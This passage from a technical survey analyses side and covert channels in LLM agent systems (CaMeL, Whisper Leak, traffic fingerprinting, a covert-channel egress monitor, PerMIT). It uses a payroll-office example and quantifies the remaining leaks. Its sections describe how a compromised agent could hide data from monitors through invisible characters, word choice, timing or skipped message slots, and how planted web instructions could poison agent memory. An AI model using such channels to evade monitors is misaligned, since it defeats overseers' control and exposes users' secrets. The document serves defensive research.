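CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, aims to prevent untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. One language model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A second reads untrusted material and returns values in a fixed format. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels before every tool call.

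The labels describe the values in a tool call, but secrets can also affect how the plan runs. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three such leaks, which could occur in the payroll office as follows:

- The plan requests the same public web page once for each planned dismissal. Every request is harmless, but the website's log shows the number of dismissals.
- The plan stops with an error if the list isn't empty, so whether it finishes reveals one bit.
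- The plan takes longer when the list is longer, and an outsider times it.

For loops, they propose switching on a *strict mode* automatically whenever a secret determines the number of repetitions. In this mode, the system blocks tool calls that change something or asks the user to confirm them. This may not stop the leak in the example, because requesting a public page changes nothing. They also suggest limiting the number of repetitions, which reduces the leak, but a loop that can run between zero and seven times still reveals up to three bits. Finally, they suggest combining the repeated calls into one bulk request, which works if the size of the request doesn't depend on the secret.

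The recommended remedy for leaks through errors is for tools to return success and failure in the same format, with the same timing and structure. For leaks through timing, the suggested remedies are to pad each sensitive operation to its longest possible duration and to remove precise clocks from untrusted code. Removing clocks helps only against an observer inside the system, since the payroll office's correspondents have their own clocks.

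Tallam and Miller don't measure any of these remedies. Their separate proposal to save time by storing and reusing plans for common requests could add a leak. If several users share the stored plans, a fast response may reveal that someone else has made the same request. Researchers have demonstrated a similar leak in services that share cached work between users.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaMeL paper left formal verification to future work. Tallam and Miller suggest proving noninterference for the interpreter. As with the payroll model, such a proof would cover timing only if the formal model of the interpreter included a clock.

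### Encrypted traffic

To get the payroll agent's next step, the framework sends the text so far to the language-model provider over an encrypted connection. Encryption hides the content but not the amount of data, because an encrypted message is the size of the original plus a constant. Many providers *stream* their replies, sending each token as soon as the language model produces it. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, can record the size and arrival time of each packet.

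McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether these records reveal a conversation's topic. They sent 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to each of 28 language models, 100 times per version, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet records for 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

The paper's main score combines *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall*, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. In the paper's table, the best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 language models, although the text gives 17. The lowest score was 71.2%. Scores also depend on the service that provides the language model. For GPT-4o mini, the score was 98.6% through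 OpenAI and 93.4% through Microsoft.

An observer looking for rare conversations has a harder task. Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about the topic. If the classifier has recall *r* and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the unrelated conversations, then

precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*).

For 17 language models, McDonald and Bar Or project a precision of 100% at a recall of 20%. This means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a fairly small test. Judging from the paper's figures, the test probably contained about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among 2,343 gives a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what the paper reports for four models. By the 3/*n* formula, a test with no false alarms is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.13%. At that rate, the precision at 20% recall would be only 1.5%.

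Even then, a flagged conversation would be about 150 times as likely as a random one to be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections. They note that a real observer could collect more training data and watch the same user repeatedly. However, they tested only one topic, and ordinary traffic is more varied than their test traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the leak in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some other providers had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. This padding lowered the attack's score against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or, who both work at Microsoft, think the remaining leak is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques, though better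 techniques could change that.

An agent framework can request whole replies instead of streaming them, which gives an observer one total size and one delay per step rather than a measurement for each token. The framework gains little from streaming because it can't run a tool call until the call is complete, but users of a chat service might find waiting for whole replies annoying.

Those totals may still reveal information, because tools produce distinctive traffic patterns. An agent that generates images, for example, typically sends some text, pauses, and then transfers a large file. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise such patterns in encrypted traffic between users and agents. It identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy, and which of five kinds of activity the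 agent was performing with 94.1% accuracy.

The team then inferred users' occupations from the agents they used. The top three guesses included the correct occupational group, out of 12, for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful. With all 923 occupations in the dataset, accuracy fell to 58.9%. If the groups were equally common, three random guesses would include the correct one 25% of the time.

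The simulation may make the task too easy, because the same occupational database supplied both the users and much of the information for linking agents to jobs. But the method achieved a similar 69.1% using the preferences of 49 real people, though with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be between about 56% and 82%. Zhang and colleagues suggest dummy packets, batching and traffic shaping as defences, but say that evaluating them comprehensively remains an open challenge.

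Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *PolicySniff* that a program sharing a graphics processor with an agent's language model could often infer which of two known approval rules was in the agent's prompt. They recommend enforcing such rules outside the language model.

### Messages that carry hidden data

A compromised agent could also create covert channels in messages that the policy permits, by encoding data in invisible characters, word choice or the time between messages. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) presents a monitor meant to limit how much information can leave this way. The monitor rewrites messages to remove places where data could be hidden, and controls when each message is sent.

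To measure what remains, Metere hides random bits in messages, passes them through the monitor and tries to recover them. If X is a hidden bit and Y the recovered one, the remaining capacity is their *mutual information*,

I(X; Y) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where the sum covers all four combinations of *x* and *y*. It is one bit if Y always equals a random X, and zero if Y is independent of X.

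By default, the monitor makes only changes that shouldn't affect a reader, such as removing invisible characters. This closed five of the nine content channels in the main results. The other four, which use spacing, punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded data, still carried all the hidden data, although the monitor flagged every attempt. With all its defences active, measured capacity fell to zero for all nine. Each result comes from only 20 trials, and Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, designed both the monitor and the attacks. The results don't rule out leaks through attacks that weren't tested.

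If the monitor rewrites a message after a person has approved it, the text sent is no longer the text they approved. The payroll office would therefore have to rewrite each message before requesting approval.

The monitor also keeps a *capacity ledger*, which gives each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. A block of *n* characters in the common base64 encoding can carry at most 6*n* bits, so the monitor deducts 1,200 bits for 200 characters. When the budget runs out, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. This limits only the estimated leak, so data that the monitor doesn't recognise isn't deducted. An outsider who can read messages at several destinations can also receive up to the sum of their budgets.

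Rounding send times left about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity. Releasing messages on a fixed schedule reduced the measured capacity to zero, because the gaps no longer depended on when the agent tried to send. But this test assumed that the agent always had another message ready. An agent that leaves some scheduled slots empty can still signal one bit per slot, unless the system fills the empty slots with dummy messages, which Metere's monitor doesn't do by default. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send anything.

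### Saying which channels a proof closes

*PerMIT* protects agents that store notes between sessions. An instruction planted on a web page could enter these notes and influence the agent weeks later. PerMIT therefore doesn't let the agent's main language model read untrusted notes. The model receives only a reference to each one. To use the content, it must go through a gate that displays the exact text and its source. A person, another language model or both then decide whether to confirm it.

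Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems and have checked the versions for a single user in Lean. The first states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that somebody confirmed for that tool. The second is a form of noninterference. Take two runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the same user input, random choices and schedule, but different untrusted notes. If DT(ρ) is everything the gate displays and decides in run ρ, and Beh(ρ) is everything the main language model does, then

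DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Untrusted notes can affect the language model's behaviour only through the gate. The theorems' conditions allow the channels to be sorted into those that PerMIT closes, those assumed to be absent and those acknowledged to remain open.

| Channel | Status |
|---|---|
| An unconfirmed value from the notes goes out in a web address, search query or file path | Closed |
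| Untrusted notes influence the agent without appearing at the gate | Closed |
| The gate's display or decisions, including refusals, influence the agent | Conceded |
| The agent reuses a confirmed value with the same tool, for another purpose | Conceded |
| Untrusted notes change the schedule | Assumed away |
| The gate displays the wrong text, or a note has the wrong source label | Assumed away |

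The third row includes the leak that ARM is meant to prevent. If the gate refuses a value in one run and confirms it in the other, DT differs, and the theorem allows the agent to behave differently afterwards.

These theorems concern integrity, so they don't guarantee that all secrets stay confidential. A password the user typed counts as trusted, and PerMIT lets the agent pass it to a sensitive tool without confirmation. The payroll office would need a separate rule about where such values may go.

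### Comparing the remedies

The percentages in the table are *Whisper Leak*'s classification scores for GPT-4o mini. McDonald and Bar Or highlighted this model because it was very vulnerable and the defences did not work well on it.

| Remedy | Cost | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-form replies | The agent doesn't learn why a call failed | Whether the call succeeded |
| Sending tokens in batches of five | Text appears in bursts | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% |
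| Random padding | Every message is longer | Score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Extra packets at random times | Two to three times the traffic | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% |
| Fixed release schedule | Every message may have to wait | Empty slots and late messages |
| Separate hardware | The company can't share machines | Refusals, message content and network traffic |
| Fewer outward channels | The agent can do less | Whatever the remaining channels carry |

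The three traffic defences have similar effects here, but the results vary widely between language models. Adding extra packets reduced the attack's score based on packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but had no benefit for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a simulation, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models, but the attack still scored about 99% on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 services, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time. A provider therefore has to test a defence on its own service.

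An attacker can average out random padding and random delays by measuring repeatedly, as with the network noise in the payroll example. A fixed size or schedule leaves nothing to average, but every message must then be as large or as slow as the worst case. A fixed delay of several minutes after approval probably wouldn't bother anyone using the payroll agent, which sends only a few emails a day, but it would make a chat service unusable.

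Removing a channel avoids the need to estimate its capacity. The office could, for example, let only an APPA child branch read the salaries and limit its answers to yes or no. The time taken to answer may still reveal something, so the office would also have to keep that time constant.

### When a few bits matter

If the office releases at most one message a minute on a fixed schedule, with no dummy messages, a compromised agent could signal about one bit a minute by using or skipping each slot. The table shows how long three kinds of secret would take to leak.

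| Secret | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-megabyte file | 80 million bits | 152 years |
| A random password of 12 characters | 79 bits | 79 minutes |
| Whether an employee has a particular illness | at most 1 bit | 1 minute |

The limit protects the file nearly as well as closing the channel would, unless the file contains a short secret, such as a salary or a password, which would leak much sooner than the whole file.

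A partial leak of the password may be enough for an outsider to guess the rest. An outsider who has learned 50 of the 79 bits has about 420 million possibilities left, which a computer can try quickly if nothing limits the number of attempts. A password chosen from a list of a million common ones contains only about 20 bits, so a ten-bit leak leaves about 1,000 possibilities. The office can protect a password by replacing it before enough bits have leaked. If it issues a new random password every half hour, at most 30 bits of each can leak this way.

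An illness can't be replaced, and a limit on the rate doesn't help when the first bit is the whole secret. Even an unreliable observation can do harm. If 1% of employees have the illness and an outsider's reading is right nine times in ten, a positive reading raises the probability for that employee to

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8.3%.

Two independent positive readings raise it to 45%. To protect a fact like this, the office has to make everything the outsider can observe the same for both answers, including the size and timing of each message and whether a message goes out at all.
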